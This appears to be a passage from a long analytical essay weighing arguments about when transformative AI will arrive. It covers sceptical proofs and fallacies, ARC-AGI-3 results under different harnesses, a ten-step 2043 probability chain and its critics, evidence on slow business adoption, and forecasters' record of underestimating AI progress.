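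Third, Mitchell criticizes the language people use to describe AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it did. He called such names wishful mnemonics. Mitchell finds them in an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and in the names of tests. Machines have outscored people on a benchmark with "Reading Comprehension" in its name by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, without being able to read as people do.

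Her remaining example is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites a 2020 report whose author thought that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Many psychologists think that human thought depends on having a body. People understand abstract ideas partly through physical ones, and emotions help them decide what matters. On this view, a computer with the brain's processing speed could still lack much of what makes people intelligent.

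How people think is only weak evidence of how a machine must think. Two programs can sort the same list in quite different ways, and a capable AI might likewise match human results without a body. Systems trained mainly on text and images have achieved more without one than a strict reading of Mitchell's view would suggest.

The larger weakness is that finding fallacies in optimistic predictions doesn't show that AGI is hard to build. If someone predicts AGI by 2035 because a chess program won a match, exposing the bad reasoning removes a reason for the prediction but gives no reason to think AGI won't arrive by then. Mitchell's paper is very useful as a checklist for reading announcements, but it offers little evidence that AGI is far off.

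### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no learning method can produce human-like AI from data in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that systems built in the next few decades are extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

The proof uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as n². A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps for a problem of size 100. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. The proof shows that the paper's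 problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

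Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what her program does in situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program only has to do a little better than that. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of working also shrinks no faster than that.

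To show that her task is intractable, the authors connect it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. The rest is a proof by contradiction:

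1. Suppose that a fast learning method M can solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. M returns a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does. M has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

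The strings and labels in step 2 need not have anything to do with people, so the argument works only if M can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Dr. Ingenia, however, needs a method that works on human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this switch from human behaviour to arbitrary distributions as the central flaw. The argument shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is among the things that no fast method can learn.

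Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the mathematics doesn't change, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

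Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their writing mostly follows grammar. A learning method can exploit such patterns through its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern its design makes easy to find. Convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images, but they would fail on arbitrary data. Children are a further reason for doubt, since they learn to act like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases.

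One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, since human working memory is small. People who use pen and paper write down intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. Many of the algorithms people carry out are also published as computer code. He doesn't claim that AGI can be learned from data, and he accepts that researchers may never find the right biases. But whether they will is an empirical question that a theorem about arbitrary data can't settle.

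Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of current AI by calling the systems decoys, which look human in casual use but fail under rigorous testing. New systems can provide evidence about that prediction, but it is hard to refute. A machine that does worse than people on a careful test supports it, and if a machine does much better, they can say that it is not behaving like a human either.

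Even if the proof were repaired, it would be more relevant to a goal of cognitive science than to when transformative AI will arrive, because transformative AI does not have to be human-like.

### The argument from missing parts

Many AI researchers who expect no proof of impossibility still think that present systems lack something essential. Their argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as having a model of the world, learning continually and learning from few examples.
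2. Today's systems lack at least one of them.
3. Larger versions of today's systems will lack it too.
4. AGI therefore has to wait for a new idea, which may take decades.

A world model is an internal picture of how an environment works that lets a system predict the effects of an action. Continual learning means improving from experience after training, without losing earlier skills.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, emphasizes world models. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asked how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and suggested that people already have models of how the world behaves. The psychologist Gary Marcus emphasizes common sense, and has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Mitchell quotes Marcus's comparison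 of Go with charades, which children can play but which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

François Chollet, a software engineer who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues in *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook Deep Learning with Python, that when language models seem to pick up a new skill from a handful of examples, they are really retrieving and reapplying one of the millions of small procedures they memorised in training. He gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data contained no such sofas.

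The argument depends most on its third premise, which is easy to confuse with the second. A system that lacks an ability today may still gain it through scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Mitchell described this in 2021 as an open dispute. Some researchers thought that more layers and more data would produce real understanding, and others thought that something more fundamental was missing. Researchers can tell by tracking performance as models grow. If it stays flat from one generation to the next, something fundamental is probably missing, but if it rises while the basic method stays the same, scaling is supplying the ability. Engineers may also be able to add the ability from outside the model, for example by giving it a better way to keep notes.

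### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet and his colleagues built their tests to expose what AI still lacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation ran its 2025 contest under the slogan "New ideas still needed".

ARC Prize's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan effective moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for puzzle skill, and found that people can solve every game.

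When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper on the benchmark. On July 24, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On September 3, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

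The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the model's input limit. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move.

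| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Much of what Astra seemed to lack in the Standard harness was a way to keep track of what it had already worked out, which ordinary software engineering supplied. OpenAI had noticed the same thing with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which by the company's account had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the settings, which retain reasoning and condense the history. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official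 leaderboard had got past the first.

A low score can therefore understate a model's ability. But comparing scores from different harnesses can also overstate progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's own earlier coverage, gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large gain over the previous model under identical conditions, so better note-keeping software cannot explain it. The scores don't show whether the gain came from a larger training run or new training methods, so they don't establish that scaling supplied the ability, though they do show that developers found a way to supply it within months.

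How Astra played is relevant to each of the supposedly missing parts. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with moving guards, one program modelled the patrols and another compared the predictions with what happened. A system that predicts and checks its predictions has a world model in at least a limited sense. The notes are also explicit symbols of the kind that Marcus says networks need, although a trained network produced them without engineers adding a separate reasoning system. This evidence weakens LeCun's objection less, because he is mainly concerned with the physical world, which is continuous and unpredictable, while these games are deterministic and turn-based.

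The result on learning from few examples surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than people do. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling this a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments.

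Chollet's claim that language models only retrieve memorised procedures is now harder to defend. Astra may still be combining pieces it learned in training, and developers could have practised on the games ARC Prize has made public. But if combining old pieces is enough to master an unfamiliar game in half the usual number of moves, this limits a model less than his chapter implies.

Astra has shown only one of two kinds of data efficiency. It needs little experience of a new game, but only after training on an enormous amount of material. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper that defends AI as a model of human learning, grants that today's systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. Needing so much data doesn't matter for many purposes, since a company can train a model once and use it a million times, but it matters a great deal in fields where data are scarce, such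 as research on rare diseases or on materials that nobody has made before.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI's Astra got a near-perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name, and McDermott's warning about names applies. ARC Prize, which launched the benchmark, declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize had set this standard before the result, announcing at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

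Sceptics can fairly cite this refusal, but the foundation also conceded that the result was meaningful progress towards generalisation, the ability its tests exist to measure. It plans to keep building harder tests as AI improves, so machines will usually do badly on some benchmark. A low score on a new test will therefore support the difficulty premise only if it stays low.

Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 also weakens one of the better reasons for expecting AGI to arrive late, which is that it may still need several independent achievements. Doing well on these games requires exploring, modelling, choosing goals and planning. These look like separate achievements, but a single new model got much better at the whole combination at once. Abilities that improve together are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a chance of achieving them all.

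Continual learning is the strongest candidate for an ability that AI still lacks. Astra's notes help it within a game, but playing doesn't change its network, so it gets no better from one game to the next unless someone saves its notes or retrains it. A laboratory can hire people to do the physical work for an AI, but it would struggle to run a ten-year project with a researcher who never got better at the job. Better notes may be enough for long projects too, but a test made of short games can't show whether they are.

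## Whether capable AI would transform the world quickly

Someone can accept that AI will soon do most kinds of mental work and still expect the world to change slowly. On this view, the main difficulty is putting AI to use. It has to be cheap to run and reliable enough to trust, it needs huge numbers of chips and robots, and organisations have to restructure around it. Any one of these could take longer than the research.

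### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, turned this view into a calculation. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all ten is then the product:

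P(A and B and C …) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
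| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is low mainly because it is the product of ten estimates, most of which are not especially pessimistic. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of about 11%. For an overall chance of 50%, each step would need about 93%.

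The 0.4% is far below the prior from Davidson's formula, which gives AGI about a 5% chance over the twenty years from 2023, using his central first-year chance of 1/300. Part of the gap arises because the 0.4% is for AI that can do nearly all human work, including plumbing and nursing. The authors said they would have given a higher figure for AI that was only as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world's output. Either might be enough for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so 0.4% is too low as an estimate for transformative AI in the sense used here, even if every step in the calculation is right.

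The result is also sensitive to a few of the estimates. The table below changes some of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms from 60% to 90%, fast learning from 40% to 80% | 1.2% |
| Running cost from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| All three of these changes | 6.0% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |

Three changes multiply the estimated probability of transformative AI by fifteen. But even someone certain about the algorithms, the learning, the cost, the robots and the chips would still put the probability below 50%, because the five possible derailments together have a 62% chance of stopping progress in time.

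### When multiplying many steps misleads

The multiplication rule is exact, so the calculation can go wrong only if the estimates are inaccurate or some of the steps are not necessary. Critics of such chains raise both problems, often calling them the "multiple stage fallacy".

Multiplying the standalone probabilities of several steps gives the wrong answer when the steps are correlated. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI is an easy problem, with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, and an even chance that it is a hard one, with a 30% chance at each. Each step on its own has a 60% chance of success, and multiplying these gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is about 30%, nearly four times as high. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the probability of each step, given success at the earlier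 ones, should rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that factors such as AI progress, running costs and chip production are massively correlated, but replied that their estimates already allow for this. For example, their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would have been much lower otherwise. This is the right method, but it is very hard to apply. To estimate the tenth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which nine doubtful things have happened. The people who expected those things would have been right nine times, so the forecaster should trust their view of the tenth.

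Conditional estimates do not help if a step can be bypassed. In an exchange with the authors on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic named Paul compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and each has an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is 1/32, or about 3%. But if they are also symmetrically distributed, the chance that their sum is above average is one half, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another.

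AI seems to have many such trade-offs. Paul pointed out that very powerful AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while human-level AI would need better ones. Computing power can also make up for weak algorithms. Another participant imagined physically impossible chips that supplied about 10⁵⁰ calculations, and thought the algorithms of 2023 would then probably be enough for AGI. If so, better algorithms mainly reduce the computing AGI needs, and the 60% for algorithms and the 16% for cost partly count the same obstacle twice. The authors rejected the comparison with random sums. Paul conceded that their cost estimate allows for software much more efficient than the brain, so they had not ignored trade-offs entirely.

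The derailment estimates also depend on the technical ones. The 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, which is higher than the chance that no war happens. The figure is this low because the authors expected AGI, if it came at all, to come close to the deadline, when a short delay would be enough to miss it. They accepted that derailment becomes much less likely if AGI turns out to be easy. Anyone who raises the technical estimates therefore has to raise the chances of avoiding derailment too, so the last four rows of the second table are too low. Paul also complained that the list includes events that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up.

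The authors asked him to put his own numbers into their framework, but he declined because he could not tell exactly what event each step described. He and the authors agreed that their disagreement came mainly from different views of how fast AI would improve itself. If it improves slowly, people have to solve the steps one at a time as separate problems, but if it improves quickly, solving the first few makes the others much easier.

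The multiplication objection shows that 0.4% is too small to take literally, and that the list is more useful as a set of possible obstacles to check one by one. It does not show that transformative AI is near, because a chain with fewer steps and better estimates could still give a low probability.

### What has happened to the steps since 2023

The estimate for fast learning rested on an argument about feedback. One author explained that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, could learn quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result. But traffic simulations are imperfect and real collisions are expensive, so self-driving car companies had to collect data by driving millions of miles.

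Since then, developers have used large amounts of automatic trial and error to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The results have been very good. Williams lists, from 2026 alone, thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI found in widely used software, and a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The earlier argument predicts this success on tasks where feedback is easy to get, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where it isn't. Williams struggled to imagine, for example, how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children.

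He also wrote that the step would be much easier than forecast if early AGIs needed very little experience to learn a task. GPT-6 Astra provided some evidence of this by mastering most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person, though those games are also simulations.

The cost estimate looks much worse. It required computing for AGI to become about 100,000 times more efficient. Paul read it as also implying that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ useful calculations per second. A language model performs roughly two calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in its network) for each word fragment it writes. A model that uses a trillion parameters and writes 100 fragments per second therefore performs 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 500,000 times fewer than the lower figure for the brain. Even if the best current systems perform a hundred times more than this, the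 brain figure is still thousands of times higher.

Yet such systems can do long, skilled tasks. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 newsletter article, tests by the research group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. METR cautions that measurements at that length are noisy. For tasks like these, a comparison with the brain greatly overstates how much computing AI needs. Tasks that AI still can't do may need far more computing, but 16% now looks too low for mental work.

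The paper makes a good argument about robots that does not depend on AI. According to the paper, many people around the world would gladly operate a robot by remote control for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone was hiring them. These operators already have general intelligence, so the robot bodies must have been inadequate or too expensive. Better language models do not directly solve either problem.

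Spending on data centres has grown enormously, which makes the step on chips and power more likely, although supplying enough of both to do nearly all human work would take far more spending. About three of the twenty years have passed without any of the five derailments. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, this raises the chance of avoiding all five only from 38% to 44%.

On this evidence, the three higher estimates in the second table are reasonable, though others could defend different ones. With these estimates, the chance that AI can do nearly all human work by 2043 is about 6%, before any correction for trade-offs or for the extra time that early success would leave. Most of the remaining doubt concerns robots, chips and derailments, but robots and chips matter much less if AI can transform science and office work without replacing manual workers.

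### AI as a normal technology

The ten steps describe how AI might come to do nearly all work cheaply, but they leave out how long people take to adopt technology that is already available. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focused on this delay in an influential 2025 essay. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades.

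In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides technological change into four stages. Large language models are an invention, a new method with new capabilities. An AI code editor is a product built on that invention. People who use it to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Adaptation comes last, when habits and organisations change to suit the technology. For instance, software might become extremely personal because anyone can have a program made. Rapid progress in the first stage does not guarantee rapid progress in the others.

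Narayanan emphasises that a buyer cannot tell from a test of a model whether a product that contains it will be useful. An essay he wrote with Kapoor gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Electrification shows why adaptation can take so long. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took about forty years, although the motors worked from the start.

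According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his forecast if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a sensible test because a benchmark score cannot show whether ordinary people can use a product as sold. The same commenter stressed that Narayanan expects AGI eventually, but later than others think and only after people have used AI extensively in the real world.

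The view that AI is a normal technology has more in common with *AI 2027* than people often assume. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote with three contributors to *AI 2027*, describes where the two sides agree. Both expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and to behave like a normal technology until something much stronger than today's systems exists. They expect AI to reach top scores on most current benchmarks soon, but think it may still fail at mundane tasks. They also agree that AGI in the strong sense may not arrive this decade, and that it would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future.

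This last agreement narrows the dispute a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine that does everything a person can will appear before society has had time to adapt to weaker ones. They do not claim that society could take decades to absorb such a machine. So the evidence on slow adoption supports their forecast only if the systems firms are adopting now resemble those that would transform the world.

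### What firms had gained by 2026

The share of US firms that say they use AI in the Census Bureau's regular survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, half will use it in less than three. Either would be fast compared with electrification, but firms count as users long before they reorganise their work around AI.

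Large companies have gone further, but fewer report an effect on profit than one might expect. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies report these effects themselves, and the share could stay constant even if profits from AI grew at the companies that already had them. Companies also usually pay for a new technology before they benefit from it. Still, if agents were already easy to use profitably, the share should have risen.

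Programming is the best place to look for a large effect, because AI is especially good at it and programmers were early adopters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple model shows how such a large gain can shrink. Suppose that writing code takes up a share p of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. The speed of the whole process is then:

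1 / (1 − p + p/2.8)

This gives the observed 1.3 if p is about 36%. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, testing it, and fixing what users complain about. If AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. The model is crude, since more coding activity does not always mean faster coding, and AI probably helps with some of the other work too. But the same arithmetic applies wherever AI speeds up one part of a job and people do the rest at the old pace.

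Companies also have to trust AI before they hand over control. The newsletter article on Mythos argues that a new record for how long an AI can work alone will not by itself persuade them. That caution is reasonable, because if an AI does a 16-hour task correctly half the time, someone has to check every result, and checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

All these findings are more likely if transformation takes decades than if it is only a few years away, so they favour the difficulty premise, but only modestly. Transformation could come as late as 2036 and still fit the near-term premise, and someone who expects the main change in the 2030s, after AI has become more reliable, would also have predicted unimpressive profits in 2026.

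### Direction, speed and scale

Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI capabilities are advancing quickly but doubts that superintelligence is about to remake the world. His conclusion fits this evidence well. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that people who expect such a transformation are wrong about its speed and scale, not that AI is heading towards a different outcome. AI may improve itself more slowly than they expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and the changes may be more gradual.

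Speed matters a great deal to the near-term premise, because that premise sets a date. If AI brings about a second industrial revolution over forty years, people who predicted it by 2036 will have been right about AI's effects but wrong about the timing. Scale matters less, because AI could fall far short of superintelligence and still be transformative.

The "arrival" of transformative AI can mean the point when people feel its effects or the point when the change can no longer be stopped. Slow adoption mainly delays the first, and the second may come long before firms have finished reorganising.

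In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground between the two camps on how fast the world would change. The camps expect different things to set the pace. If organisations have to adapt at every stage, progress in the laboratory can speed up change only to a limited extent. If automated research can remove the obstacles by itself, the world might change slowly for years and then very quickly.

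### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might help companies adopt it, for instance by connecting itself to a company's old software, testing the result and training the staff. Past technologies could not do this kind of work, as an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Research into robots, chips and cheaper computing is also largely mental work, so AI that automates research could itself remove several of the ten obstacles.

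Paul made a version of this argument in his exchange with the authors. People can learn to do research and development after about twenty years of experience. An AI that learned no more efficiently would need two years if it and its environment both ran ten times as fast. It could then help automate physical work. One of the authors accepted that this was a possible route even to an AI swimming instructor, his own example. An AI might become excellent at AI research, use that to become excellent at many other tasks, and apply what it had learned to teaching children to swim, without any child drowning while it learned.

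Competition could also push firms to adopt AI faster than they would like. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be first with superintelligent machines because the gains would be so large. The incentive is weaker for ordinary adoption, but a firm that waits can still lose its customers to a new firm built around AI, which doesn't have to reorganise.

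How much time all this saves depends on how much of the work has to wait for people or the physical world. If such waiting takes up a fifth of a project's time, AI can make the project at most five times as fast. In software, that share might become very small. In medicine, trial patients have to live through the months that the trial measures, and a regulator has to trust the result. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, though better robots would shorten this. AI might therefore transform some industries well before others, and economy-wide averages would hide the early changes.

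The effect should appear first in software. If AI is starting to take over testing, maintenance and the choice of what to build, the number of releases should begin to catch up with the amount of coding. If releases stay far behind while the models keep improving, the slow parts of the work are harder to automate than Paul assumes.

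## What it shows that AI progress surprised forecasters

Evidence about what AI can do arrives every few months, faster than evidence about adoption, and since early 2025 most of it has been better than forecasters expected. People who already believed AGI was near see this as confirmation, while many sceptics see only a series of good test scores.

Anyone who counts a lack of breakthroughs against near-term AI has to count breakthroughs in its favour. Let H be the claim that AGI arrives within ten years, and E a breakthrough in the coming year. Then:

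P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Today's probability is an average of the two probabilities a person might hold a year from now, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one is lower than today's, the other must be higher. Suppose someone gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance, thinks a breakthrough this year is 20% likely, and would drop to 8% after a quiet year. A breakthrough must then raise their estimate to 18%, because 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%. A quiet year lowers the estimate by only two points, compared with the eight a breakthrough adds, because the person expected a quiet year.

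The same rule limits how much people can expect to change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, points out that nobody should think their probability for something is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold. Someone who gives transformative AI by 2036 a 5% chance, but feels fairly sure they will raise that to 20% after seeing the next few models, holds conflicting beliefs and should raise the 5% now.

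### Tests that people named in advance

Baumann applied half of this rule in *Thoughts on short timelines* in 2018: "Conditional on short timelines, I'd expect to observe ground-breaking progress all the time." He had seen no such progress since March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and even that had not impressed him much. His example of a ground-breaking result was a system that trains on a single game and can then play many others well. He acknowledged that a lack of such results would be only weak evidence against short timelines if progress were going to speed up sharply just before AGI. But he saw little reason to expect this, since AI can hardly accelerate research before it is very capable.

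In the comments, a reader called Brian said he would count it as evidence for shorter timelines if a program learned to play Atari video games in about as many tries as a person needs. A program called EfficientZero roughly passed this test in 2021. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was slightly above that of human testers with similar practice, so it still did worse than people on nearly half the games. It also had to learn each game separately. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 fits the spirit of the test better, because the games were unfamiliar and one general model played all of them.

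Another commenter had given AGI at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Seven months later, he applied Baumann's argument to his own forecast. He reasoned that if AGI were near, DeepMind and OpenAI would obviously be making ground-breaking discoveries, and he now thought it was probably at least 30 years away. If seven months without such discoveries was a good reason to lengthen his estimate that much, the results of 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to shorten it again.

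Brian also proposed a harder test, in which an AI would do a corporate executive's entire job, including strategy and meetings, as well as a human could. No AI system has passed it. He had thought from the start that coordinating many skills might be the hardest part of AGI, so he could accept the Atari result as real evidence and still expect AGI to take a long time.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

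The Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament in 2022. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that score in July 2025.

The institute also runs LEAP, a forecasting panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with 18 months of results. He had joined the panel in August 2025, and his forecasts for two of its benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The figures in the table come from his account,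 except those in the first row.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters, 2022) | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
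| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

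Forecasters made their largest errors about AI in mathematics and programming, and much smaller ones about its use at work. Most were right about its effect on the economy as a whole, which is the measure closest to what "transformative" means.

### How far others have checked the mathematics

The 2054 forecast is the largest miss in the table, so it matters whether the proofs are correct. Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Once a proof passes, the main remaining risk is that the theorem stated in the code differs from the one mathematicians intended.

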